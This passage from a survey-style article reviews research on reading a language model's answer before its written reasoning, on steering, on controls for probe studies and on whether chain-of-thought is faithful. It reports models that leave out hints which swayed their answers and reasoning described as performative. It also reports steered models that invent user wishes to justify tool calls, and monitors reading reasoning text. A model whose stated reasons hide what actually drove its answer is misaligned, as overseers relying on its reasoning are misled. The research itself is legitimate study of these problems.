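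| Gemma-3-27B | Rhyme word, patched | Lines with the new rhyme | 85% | Ma and Rui |
| Gemma-3-27B | Line break, patched | Lines with the new rhyme | 67% | Ma and Rui |
| Qwen3-32B | Rhyme word, patched | Lines with the new rhyme | 76% | Ma and Rui |
| Qwen3-32B | Line break, patched | Lines with the new rhyme | 1% | Ma and Rui |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Rhyme word, patched | Lines with the new rhyme | 75% | Ma and Rui |
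| Llama-3.1-70B | Line break, patched | Lines with the new rhyme | 2% | Ma and Rui |
| Gemma 2 2B | Line break, patched | Lines with the new rhyme | 0.9%, against 0.3% without the patch | Jacopin |
| Gemma 2 2B | Just before the last word, steered | Probability of the injected word | 48% | Jacopin |

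## Answers that can be read before the written reasoning

A rhyme comes a few words after the line break, but when a model reasons in writing, its answer can come hundreds of words after the question. The reasoning in between is meant to produce that answer. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) examined the activations just before the first word of the reasoning to find out whether the answer already existed.

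The experiments used five small models, two from the Gemma 2 family and three from Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence about history contains an anachronism (such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima), whether a statement follows from clues about the order of some objects, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether an action is socially acceptable. Each prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:".

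### A probe at the colon

The colon in that phrase is the last token before the reasoning. For 500 training questions per task, the researchers recorded the model's state x at the colon and the answer it eventually gave. At each layer they averaged the states that led to a yes, did the same for those that led to a no, and subtracted:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no).

The score of a new question is the cosine of the angle between its state and w:

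s = (x · w) / (|x| |w|).

A high score predicts a yes. The probe consists only of this one direction, so it has little capacity to compute the answer itself.

Cox and colleagues measured its success by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen question that ended in yes scores higher than a randomly chosen one that ended in no. Suppose three yes questions score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and two no questions score 0.5 and 0.1. The yes question scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

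On 500 new questions per task, the AUC was at least 0.988 for anachronisms and social questions in all five models. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 for sport and from 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. According to Cox and colleagues, the AUC is lower on some tasks because reasoning is useful for them. On logical deduction, writing out the steps raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65.4% to 89.6%, so the model probably works out much of the answer after the colon. This doesn't explain the lowest AUC, 0.688 for Gemma 2 2B on logical deduction, because reasoning didn't improve that model's accuracy on the task.

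The probe predicts the model's own answer, right or wrong. The models got between 12% and 33% of the anachronism questions wrong, so a probe that detected only the correct answer would have had a much lower AUC. The models also sampled their responses with some randomness. If an answer had depended heavily on which words the sampler drew, no score computed beforehand could have predicted it this well. But a probe can succeed without detecting a decision, for instance by picking up the word the model is about to write, as *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out.

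### A leaning or a settled answer

An answer that can be predicted at the colon, before the model writes its reasoning, may still come from that reasoning. A model asked about the iPhone at Iwo Jima will almost always write that iPhones didn't exist in 1945, and it could then take its answer entirely from that sentence. In that case, the state at the colon contains a leaning, which makes one answer likely by making a certain kind of reasoning likely. A settled answer would stay the same even if the reasoning went differently.

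Cox and colleagues tested this by editing the text of 50 correct responses for each model and task. In one version, they replaced the reasoning with three dots, followed by "So the best answer is:". In the other, they used OpenAI's GPT-5 to make small changes, such as adding a negation, so that the reasoning implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the lowest and highest figures among the five models.

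| Task | AUC of the probe | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, reasoning made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | 2% to 14% | 52% to 78% |
| Social questions | 0.993 to 0.998 | 0% to 2% | 10% to 38% |
| Sport | 0.808 to 0.961 | 10% to 52% | 16% to 54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | 0% to 20% | 18% to 40% |

Removing the reasoning rarely changed the answer, except on sport, where Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B changed 32%. The models therefore didn't need the reasoning for most of these questions. But they may not have settled on an answer by the colon, because they could still work it out from the question when they had to give it. For example, Gemma 2 2B changed only 2% of its logical deduction answers, although the probe at the colon predicted them poorly.

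The wrong reasoning had its largest effect on anachronisms, where the probe was almost perfect. So an answer that can be read very easily in advance can still change in response to a contrary argument. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as "held defeasibly", meaning that the model keeps them unless something overrides them.

A model that changes its answer under these conditions may still have had one beforehand, because the wrong reasoning gives it grounds to change. The test therefore measures how firmly the model holds an answer. The models kept their answers in at least 62% of cases on social questions, but usually changed them on questions about anachronisms.

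*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), a smaller study, looked for leanings that the model's reasoning overturned. Jo told Qwen3-8B that the user wanted to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10. Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in five of the six "drive" runs examined, compared with 17% of readings from unrelated prompts.

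Jo tentatively suggests that the model defaults to walking and that long reasoning occasionally overrides this default late. Six runs are very few, though. The oracle also gave "walk" immediately before the model wrote "drive", so it may have detected the answer the question suggests rather than the model's choice at that moment.

### Steering after the colon

To test whether the direction w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added αw to the model's states at the layer where the probe worked best. On questions the model had answered correctly, they pushed towards the wrong answer, raising α in steps to a maximum of 20. This changed the answer in more than half of cases.

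That figure needs a baseline, because a model too disrupted to reason will guess, and a guess between two options is wrong half the time. The researchers therefore steered with random vectors of the same length as w and at right angles to it. At high strengths, these vectors changed about half the answers too. But w was more effective for every model and task, and the gap was widest in the 7B and 9B models, which the random vectors disturbed less. Very strong steering often produced responses with no recognisable answer, so most sweeps stopped early.

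The steered models wrote reasoning to go with their wrong answers. Qwen 2.5 1.5B had to judge whether the golfer Ada finished first, given that Mel finished above her and Mya finished below her. When steered towards yes, it wrote "Mel finished above Ada, which means Ada finished above Mel" and concluded that Ada had won. Cox and colleagues call this *confabulation*, in which a false premise supports the steered answer. In *non-entailment*, the premises are true but the answer doesn't follow from them. For example, Gemma 2 2B correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then called that same statement implausible.

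A third category, hallucination, was the most common and covers responses with false premises and a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. In a random sample of 200 responses, GPT-5-mini had labeled 108 as hallucinations, 47 as confabulations, 40 as non-entailments and five as sound. When it labeled the sample again, it gave 81.5% of the responses the same label.

Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation is a sign of intact reasoning, because the model has to select a falsehood that supports the conclusion. They also argue that non-entailment shows that the answer changed without help from the written reasoning. Both points count against the idea that steering merely broke the model, but they don't show that an answer was in place before the reasoning, because of where the researchers applied the steering.

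Cox and colleagues added αw at every token after the colon, including the tokens of the final answer. Steering the answer tokens could by itself produce the response about limes. Steering the reasoning tokens could make a false premise more likely, and the answer could then follow from that premise. Steering did not change the state at the colon, which the probe reads. The experiment therefore shows that the direction influences the answer while the model is writing, but not that the state before the reasoning fixed the answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that steering the answer tokens may account for part of the effect, and take no position on whether steering changes a commitment made in advance.

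### Deciding to use a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a model's decision whether to call a tool, which is an outside program such as a weather service. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, both trained to reason at length before they respond. The researchers gave each model a user's request with a list of available tools and recorded whether it called one. The requests came from two benchmarks, When2Call and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), and for many of them no tool was suitable.

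The probe was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability:

P(tool) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x)).

Just before the first token of the reasoning, the probes' AUC was above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. It dropped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The researchers trained a separate probe for each position, so the drop may mean that the model's state early in the reasoning carries less information about the decision, rather than that the model became less committed to it.

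The early probe agreed with the probe at the end of the reasoning in over 80% of cases. In the others, either the early probe was wrong about the model's leaning or the model changed its decision as it reasoned.

Esakkiraja and colleagues built their steering direction as Cox and colleagues did, from the average states before "tool" and "no tool" decisions. They added it to induce tool calls and subtracted it to suppress them, testing each on 100 new requests. They report that this changed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. The table shows the results at the highest steering strength.

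| Model and benchmark | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, no written reasoning | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, no written reasoning | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions at all, so general disruption is not a good explanation.

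The reasoning often justified the new decision. When asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't. Under steering, it reasoned that the user must want the volume control and set the volume to 100. Two other language models compared the reasoning with and without steering, and agreed on how to classify 58 of the calls that steering had induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. They classified 53 of these as cases where Qwen3-4B had invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call.

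Part of that result comes from the choice of requests. To induce a call, the researchers had to start from requests for which the model had made none, often because no tool fitted or some detail was missing. A call made anyway is hard to explain without inventing something. Suppressing calls mostly produced longer and more hesitant reasoning. Asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B wrote that the user hadn't named the state and ended up asking for more information. Some decisions stayed the same despite the hesitation. Asked for the weather in Quintana Roo, the model made the same call as before, after reasoning three and a half times as long.

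Unlike Cox and colleagues, Esakkiraja and colleagues changed the model's state before the reasoning. But they steered the model both while it read the prompt and while it wrote, so the steering also affected the reasoning and the decision. Their experiment can't separate an early commitment from the effect of steering at the end either.

In three of the four comparisons, steering changed roughly twice as many decisions with written reasoning as without it, which suggests that much of its effect depends on the reasoning. If steering had replaced one fixed decision with another before the reasoning began, it should have worked about equally well in both cases. However, responses with reasoning are longer and so contain more steered tokens, which may account for some of the difference.

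### Changing only the earlier state

A sharper experiment would directly change the model's state only at the last token before the reasoning. That change could still affect later tokens through attention. If the answer changed, the early state would have to be the cause.

Altering the model's early state might change the answer directly, or it might change the first few words of the reasoning, which then lead to a different conclusion. To tell these apart, an experimenter could alter the early state but force the model to repeat its original reasoning word for word. If the answer still changed, the early state would be affecting it through something other than the words. The experimenter could also give an unaltered model the reasoning that the altered model wrote. If that text were enough to change the answer, the words could produce the effect without any lasting internal decision.

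*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes an existing technique for editing a model's stored attention results for earlier tokens once, then letting the model continue normally. The strength of the edit would need adjusting, because a change at one position has less total effect than the same change at every position. In experiments on a Gemma model, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used steering factors of up to 50 at the last token of the prompt, but only up to 3 when steering every token. A negative result would be hard to interpret, since the model could recover its original answer by attending to the question again.

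Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, ran an experiment close to this one. They steered four models only at the last token of the prompt, or for five tokens starting there. Steering just one token often kept much of the effect of steering throughout. On mathematics problems, this early steering still influenced how the model formatted its final answer after the reasoning.

However, an answer's format is different from its content, and steering may affect the rest of the answer through the words the model has already written. After one steered token, a model asked about making a dangerous drug began with "Sorry" and went on to refuse. Having written "Sorry", it might well have refused without any lasting change in its state. Zhu and Zhu say that their experiments can't distinguish the effect of the written words from that of a lasting change in state.

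Cox and colleagues suggest that future experiments stop steering before the model gives its answer. If the answer still changed, the cause could not be steering acting directly on the answer tokens. But that result would fit a choice formed during the reasoning as well as one made before it.

### When a reasoning model didn't respond

Cox and colleagues repeated their tests on GPT-OSS 20B, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 on anachronisms, but on the remaining tasks it was considerably lower than in the other models. Steering changed hardly any more answers than random directions did, even on anachronisms.

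Their explanation is that reasoning models work out their answers mostly during the reasoning itself, because their training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers. The state at the colon may then contain a first guess that has little influence on the final answer. If so, the anachronism result is a case where a probe can read the answer in advance from a direction that doesn't control it.

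The steering method may also be at fault. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because they thought this design called for a different technique. They steered two other reasoning models, so reasoning training alone doesn't prevent steering from working. Their probes could also predict GPT-OSS 20B's tool decisions before the reasoning, though these early predictions matched those at the end less often than in the other two models.

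How early an answer forms also depends on the question. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that probes could read the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B very early in the reasoning when the question mainly required recalling a fact. On difficult questions with several steps, the models seemed to work out the answer as they reasoned. Qwen 2.5, a small model, also needed its reasoning for grade-school maths problems. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), it got only 1.5% of them right with no reasoning at all, so there was rarely a correct answer to read in advance.

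Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point at which a model's tentative answer becomes settled. After each step of the reasoning, they measured the probability the model assigned to its eventual answer. In several families of reasoning models, the early guesses kept changing until the model switched to a stable, confident answer, often within a single step. Later steps barely changed that answer's probability. Stopping the reasoning when a probe detected the switch shortened it by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance.

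## What a successful answer probe is reading

Cox et al. and Esakkiraja et al. used probes on a model's activations to predict its answer or tool call before it began to reason. A decision would create a regular link between the activations and the later output, but other things can create one too.

In the simplest case, an example from Hanna and Ameisen, a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6. Suppose an experimenter trains a probe to predict the number three places later from the activations at "6". The activations must represent 6, because the model needs it to write 8, so the probe only has to learn that 6 goes with 12. The probe will always be right, even if the model just adds 2 at every step and never represents 12 until it gets there.

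Ordinary text is less predictable than even numbers, but much of it still follows from what came before. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to recover several upcoming tokens from a single state of GPT-J-6B, an open model. They took the state at the end of a prompt such as "Madison Square Garden is located in", copied it into an unrelated prompt tuned to bring out its content, and let the model continue. At the best layers, this recovered later tokens with more than 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that guessed each token from the one before it.

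Accuracy was 26% where the model's confidence in its next token was below 30%, and 95% where that confidence was above 90%. Many of the correct predictions may therefore have been for text that left little choice, such as the rest of "New York City".

*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as planning if a probe succeeds. From the activations at the end of a prompt, its probes predicted features of the response including its length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal in a story and the answer to a multiple-choice question. By this definition, the model that writes even numbers is planning too. A probe could also predict length from a state that only represents the request, because a request for an essay leads to a longer response than a request for a date. When Hanna and Ameisen patched the state that predicted the animal, the story seldom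 switched to the other animal.

Activations can also contain information that has no use at that point in the text. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature learned because it helps in one place will also appear in others. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing. They trained a small transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Their probes could recover the contents of squares that did not affect the next move, though less accurately than for squares that did. Similarly, Ma and Rui could read the rhyme at the line break in Llama-3.1-70B, although the model made almost no use of it there.

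### One probe, two targets

Written reasoning often names several candidates before it settles on one. Just before the model writes each name, its activations must contain the information needed to write it. If the detective in the mystery is about to say that the cook had an alibi, the activations will represent the cook, whoever the culprit turns out to be. A probe trained to find the final answer might therefore succeed only because the model is about to write that answer.

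In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) separated the two possibilities by training the same kind of probe twice on the same activations, once to predict the next candidate the model would name and once to predict its final answer. They used DecisionDepth, a set of artificial reasoning problems in which every candidate appears once and in the same role, so surface features don't reveal the answer. Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning in writing, solved 98.7% of 1,040 problems, compared with about 18% expected from guessing.

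From the correct responses, the researchers took the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, and kept only cases in which it had not yet named the right one. This left 353 positions, and at each of them the next candidate and the final answer were different. The probe gives every candidate k a score,

s(k) = (Ux) · (Va(k)),

where x is the model's state, a(k) is the model's representation of the candidate, and U and V are learned matrices that reduce each of these to four numbers. The candidate with the highest score is the prediction.

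The chance levels for the two targets differ. With five candidates, a random guess at the final answer is right one time in five. The next candidate named is always a wrong one here, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the right answer would choose among four and be right one time in four. For K candidates, the chance levels are therefore 1/K for the final answer and 1/(K − 1) for the next mention, averaged over the problems. The *emission gap* compares how far each probe exceeds its own chance level:

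gap = [accuracy(next mention) − average of 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy(final answer) − average of 1/K].

For Qwen3.5-4B, this gives

(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.732 − 0.035 ≈ 0.70.

The reported value is 0.696, with a 95% interval from 0.648 to 0.744. The probe read the upcoming word almost perfectly, but its excess of 0.035 on the final answer could easily be due to chance. Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result, with accuracies of 0.867 and 0.240 and a gap of 0.575.

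The final answer became readable in Qwen3.5-4B only when the model was about to write it. Sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, the probe's accuracy was 0.182, which is chance. Accuracy was 0.393 at four tokens before and 0.857 at one token before, then fell to 0.389 two tokens after. Probing only the token just before the answer would therefore give high accuracy but almost no information about when the model chose the answer.

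### Answers that are readable early

Han and colleagues also found a case with the opposite result. They let Qwen3-8B reason at length about questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam with four lettered options. This time the probe used a learned attention step to weight all the activations up to the chosen position. They tested it at points throughout the reasoning where the next letter the model mentioned differed from its final answer.

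In layer 22, the probe for the next letter beat a baseline that always gave the most common letter by 0.230, and the probe for the final answer beat it by 0.628. The second probe could recover the final answer even before the model had mentioned any letter. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, it gave the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time, so it was tracking the model's choice rather than the correct answer.

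The two margins are not a fair measure of how much information the activations contain about each target, because the final answer stays the same throughout a response while the next letter keeps changing. Han and colleagues don't know why the order reversed, since the model, task, positions and probe all differed from the first experiment. One likely factor is whether a model can answer without reasoning. On DecisionDepth, Llama-3.1-8B did no better than chance when it had to answer at once, so there was probably no correct answer to read early. Many MMLU questions, by contrast, only require recalling a fact.

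That would fit the contrast Boppana and colleagues found between recall questions and harder ones in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They followed the models' reasoning with three methods. An attention probe predicted the final answer from the activations so far. In forced answering, the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately. A monitor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the unfinished reasoning and named the answer it pointed to, if any.

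On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, and the monitor caught up much later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, all three started with low accuracy and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measure the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rise over the reasoning. A difference near 0 means the answer becomes readable in the activations about as fast as it does in the text. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the two datasets was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

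When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe predicted the final answer with more than 90% confidence from the first step. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. The later steps also seem to have added little on many questions. On MMLU, stopping R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence and using the probe's answer kept 97% of the original performance with 68% fewer tokens.

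But a confident probe doesn't always indicate a settled answer. On a question about Python 3, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer based on Python 2 syntax. R1 then identified the version difference, and both its reasoning and the probe switched to another answer.

These early readings probably don't reflect a letter that R1 is about to write, because R1 seldom writes the answer letter before its conclusion on such questions. But the answer may be predictable from the question alone, as with the capital of France. The monitor can't rule this out, because it was instructed not to solve the question. Forced answering shows that the model could give the answer at that point, but the model may have worked it out only because the researchers asked.

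### What the text already gives away

A text-only baseline measures how much of a probe's success the words alone can explain. The experimenter trains a second predictor on the same prefix, without the activations, and compares it with the probe. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) did this for Qwen3-8B as it followed a group conversation and decided whether to speak. The baseline used only how often each word occurred in the conversation, giving more weight to rare words.

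Before the reasoning began, the probe's AUC was 0.664 and the baseline's was 0.631, a difference well within the variation between runs. The activations therefore showed little sign of a decision beyond what the conversation made predictable. A quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probe's AUC was still between 0.64 and 0.68. At the end it was 0.976. Mendi and Bent conclude that the decision forms late in the reasoning.

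In a version of the model trained to decide without reasoning, the probe reached 0.997 at the end of the prompt, against 0.621 for the text baseline. The method could therefore detect a decision made before any reasoning.

Both high scores come from positions just before the model writes its decision, so they may partly reflect the word it is about to write. At the end of the reasoning, the probe may also pick up a conclusion already stated in the text. The low scores along the way are better evidence that the model had not decided from the start, but they come from only 196 short, reconstructed conversations. In complete conversations, the probe found a modest early signal of the decision beyond what the text revealed.

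Mendi and Bent also had to account for a flaw in the data. The examples in which the assistant should speak came from purpose-built scenarios, while many of those in which it should stay silent came from ordinary background dialogue. A probe trained on both could score well just by recognising the kind of conversation. When the researchers compared only examples of the same kind, most of the apparent evidence for an early decision disappeared.

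For longer texts, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,000 stories by four open models. The researchers labelled each major event by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. They then trained probes on the activations at the end of one event to predict the types of later ones. In all four models, the probes did better than guesses based on the overall frequency of each type for at least four events ahead. But compared with predictors that had only the story so far, the probes were reliably better only for the next event. If a story has set up a quarrel between two friends, a careful reader could expect some later change in their friendship without seeing any activations.

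The baseline determines how demanding the test is. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's answers to physics problems would be sensitive to a shortcut. It beat a word-frequency baseline by 0.11 in AUC, but it beat a baseline built from the model's own uncertainty by only 0.033, with an interval from −0.074 to 0.141. The activations may therefore have added nothing to that simpler signal.

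### Controls for a probe study

Each control in the table tests a different way in which a probe result could mislead.

| Control | What the experimenter does | Possibility it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | Trains a predictor on the same prefix without the activations | The text already makes the answer predictable |
| Rival target | Trains the same probe to predict the next candidate named | The probe is reading the coming word |
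| Shuffled labels | Trains the probe again with the labels mixed up between examples | The score is high for reasons unrelated to the activations |
| Planted signal | Adds a known amount of the answer's representation to the activations | The probe is too insensitive to find the answer |
| Causal follow-up | Changes the state where the probe reads it and checks the final answer | The model doesn't use what the probe reads |

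With shuffled labels, a probe should score no better than chance. If it does better, the assumed chance level is wrong. In a further experiment, Han and colleagues used a probe to predict which option a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 would mention next. They expected the probe with shuffled labels to score 33%, but it scored 42.6%, because the model tended to discuss the options in order, which made some of them easier to guess. They therefore set the result aside, even though the probe with real labels had scored 79.4%.

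Training a probe on random labels can't show whether it reads out an answer or computes one. Random labels give a probe nothing consistent to learn, so even a probe able to solve the questions itself would fail with them. In the study by Boppana and colleagues, R1's attention probe scored 88.0%, and the same probe trained on random labels scored 28.2%, which is about chance. The researchers take this to mean that the probe reads out an answer and doesn't compute one. Keeping the probe small and adding a strong text-only baseline are better protection against mistaking one for the other.

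A causal follow-up needs a check that the intervention works. Han and colleagues tried to steer Qwen3.5-4B along the direction their probe was most sensitive to. They first steered it just as it was about to write its answer, when the answer should have been easiest to change. The answer changed in none of 400 cases, so they call the experiment uninterpretable and draw no causal conclusion.

In an exploratory experiment, researchers replaced the model's whole state just before one candidate's name with the state from just before another candidate's name. The model then named the other candidate in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. Its final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no intervention. This suggests that the candidate the model names next and its final answer can vary separately. But the state just before a word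 is bound to have a strong effect on that word, and the researchers had not decided in advance how small a change in the answer would count as no effect.

Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to whether steering will work. Jung and colleagues tested four story models. Gemma's probes were the most accurate, yet steering Gemma along the probe's direction did not control what kinds of event it wrote. In OLMo, whose probes were less accurate, the same method raised the share of relationship-changing events by 17 percentage points, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it by 24. The researchers steered at every token, so even the OLMo result doesn't establish that the model's state at the end of one event determines the next event.

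It also helps to track the model's own answer through the reasoning, as Scalena and colleagues did. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares this measure with probes for the carries in a calculation. The probes were similarly accurate on two versions of a model, but the answers the researchers got directly from the model changed a good deal during the reasoning and usually became consistently correct only near the end.

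### When a probe finds nothing

A probe may fail because it is the wrong kind of probe. Boppana and colleagues also tried a linear probe, which reads one position at a time, on R1's activations for MMLU. It scored 31.9%, hardly above chance, while the attention probe scored 88.0%. If they had used only the linear probe, they might have concluded that R1 had no answer until the end of its reasoning.

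The probe may also have failed to learn. When Han and colleagues tried to repeat their DecisionDepth experiment with the attention probe, only 2 of the 12 probes for the next mention in Qwen3.5-4B improved on their training examples. The information was probably there, since the simpler probe had read the next mention in the same model with 96.6% accuracy. Han and colleagues conclude that a probe's failure to train is not evidence that the information is absent.

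Even a probe that trains well can miss a weak signal, and planting signals of known strength gives some idea of how weak a signal it can miss. In the first DecisionDepth experiment, Han and colleagues did this by adding the representation of the correct candidate to each state before training the final-answer probe. The probe's accuracy was 0.975 with the signal at full strength, 0.317 at a tenth of that strength, 0.249 at about a thirtieth, and 0.221 with nothing planted. If the state did contain the final answer in this form, the signal was weaker than the smallest one they planted. The model could still represent its answer in some other form that this probe might not detect.

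A well-controlled negative result is therefore evidence against advance commitment at the position and layer tested, for the forms of representation that the probe can detect. The outcome may still have been nearly certain. At the end of the DecisionDepth prompt, before any reasoning, the probe predicted Qwen3.5-4B's final answer with an accuracy of 0.178, which is chance. Yet the model then solved 98.7% of the problems, so rerunning it from the same prompt would almost always have led to the same answer.

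## Changing the prompt to test the stated reasons

Probing is a way to look for a model's answer, while counterfactual prompting can test the reasons the model gives for it. If a change to the prompt alters the answer but the written reasoning gives only other reasons, the stated reasons left out something that affected the answer. Researchers call reasoning *faithful* when it accurately represents the process that produced the answer.

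### Hints that go unmentioned

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the design. They put a bias into the prompt, such as a pattern in where the correct answers appear in worked examples, or an answer attributed to an authority. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that these biases systematically shifted models' answers on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations never mentioned them.

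*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) measured how often reasoning models mention a hint they used. Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Where reinforcement learning had made models exploit hints more often, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

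Young ran a similar test on 12 open models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. In one, a Stanford professor believed that option was correct. In another, the question's metadata listed it as the answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted option, and the score was

acknowledgement rate = influenced responses that acknowledge the hint / all influenced responses.

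Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 influenced responses, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They acknowledged 79.4% of hints from an illicitly obtained answer key, but only 35.5% of hints that they had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation.

These figures depend on the method. R1 scored 74.8% here, against 39% in the study by Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second way of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave 82.6% overall. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so some of the switches may be ordinary variation wrongly counted as hidden influence.

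Which text a monitor reads also matters. In a keyword search, 93.0% of GPT-OSS 120B's responses influenced by the hint acknowledged it in the reasoning, and none acknowledged it in the final answer.

Planted hints are artificial, so *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for unmentioned influences in real user conversations. An AI agent picks out unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt to find the cause, sampling 30 responses to each version. One user had asked for a story about two shows from a list of 14. Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses when the show was listed first, and in 4 of 30 when it was listed last. The model's reasoning attributed the choice to the show's fame.

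Fame may still have influenced the choice if the model tends to pick the first famous title on a list. But a show's fame doesn't depend on its position in the list, so the stated reason was at best incomplete.

### Cutting short or damaging the reasoning

An experimenter can also edit the reasoning instead of the question. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. In one test, they cut off the reasoning after each sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer.

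In another test, a second model rewrote one sentence of the original model's reasoning to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. One problem said that 30% of an imaginary population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. It asked what share of the whole population owns at least four, which is 7.2%. When the rewritten sentence wrongly gave the second figure as 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

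The table gives the results for four of the tasks. The "area" measures how much the edits changed the answers. It is the area between 100% and a curve showing how often the edited reasoning leads to the original answer, so it is 0 if the answer never changes.

| Task | Area, reasoning cut short | Area, mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
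| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (mixed subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Lanham and colleagues take a small area as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, which a model produces after the conclusion is already guaranteed. On ARC Easy, though, the small area almost follows from the accuracy figures. If the model is right 96% of the time with reasoning and 96% without, the two answers must agree in at least 0.96 + 0.96 − 1 = 92% of cases, however the model reaches them. LogiQA is more informative because reasoning barely improved accuracy there, but editing the reasoning often changed the answers, so they did depend on it.

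Even if the answer stays the same after the cut, the model may not have settled on it in advance. As in the experiments where Cox and colleagues removed the reasoning, the model may work out the answer from the question when it has to give one.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applies a similar idea to 16 newer models and measures how many reasoning steps are necessary for the answer. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary, and the paper calls such reasoning "decorative". Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 54% on grade-school maths. But the percentage can also be low because steps are redundant, as when two steps each support the answer.

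Edited reasoning is also text that the model would not have written, so the model's answer may change because the text is odd. When Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with long strings of dots, accuracy fell slightly on some tasks, perhaps because the model had seen nothing similar in training. An unchanged answer can also mislead, because a model that relies on its reasoning throughout may correct a planted mistake and reach its original answer.

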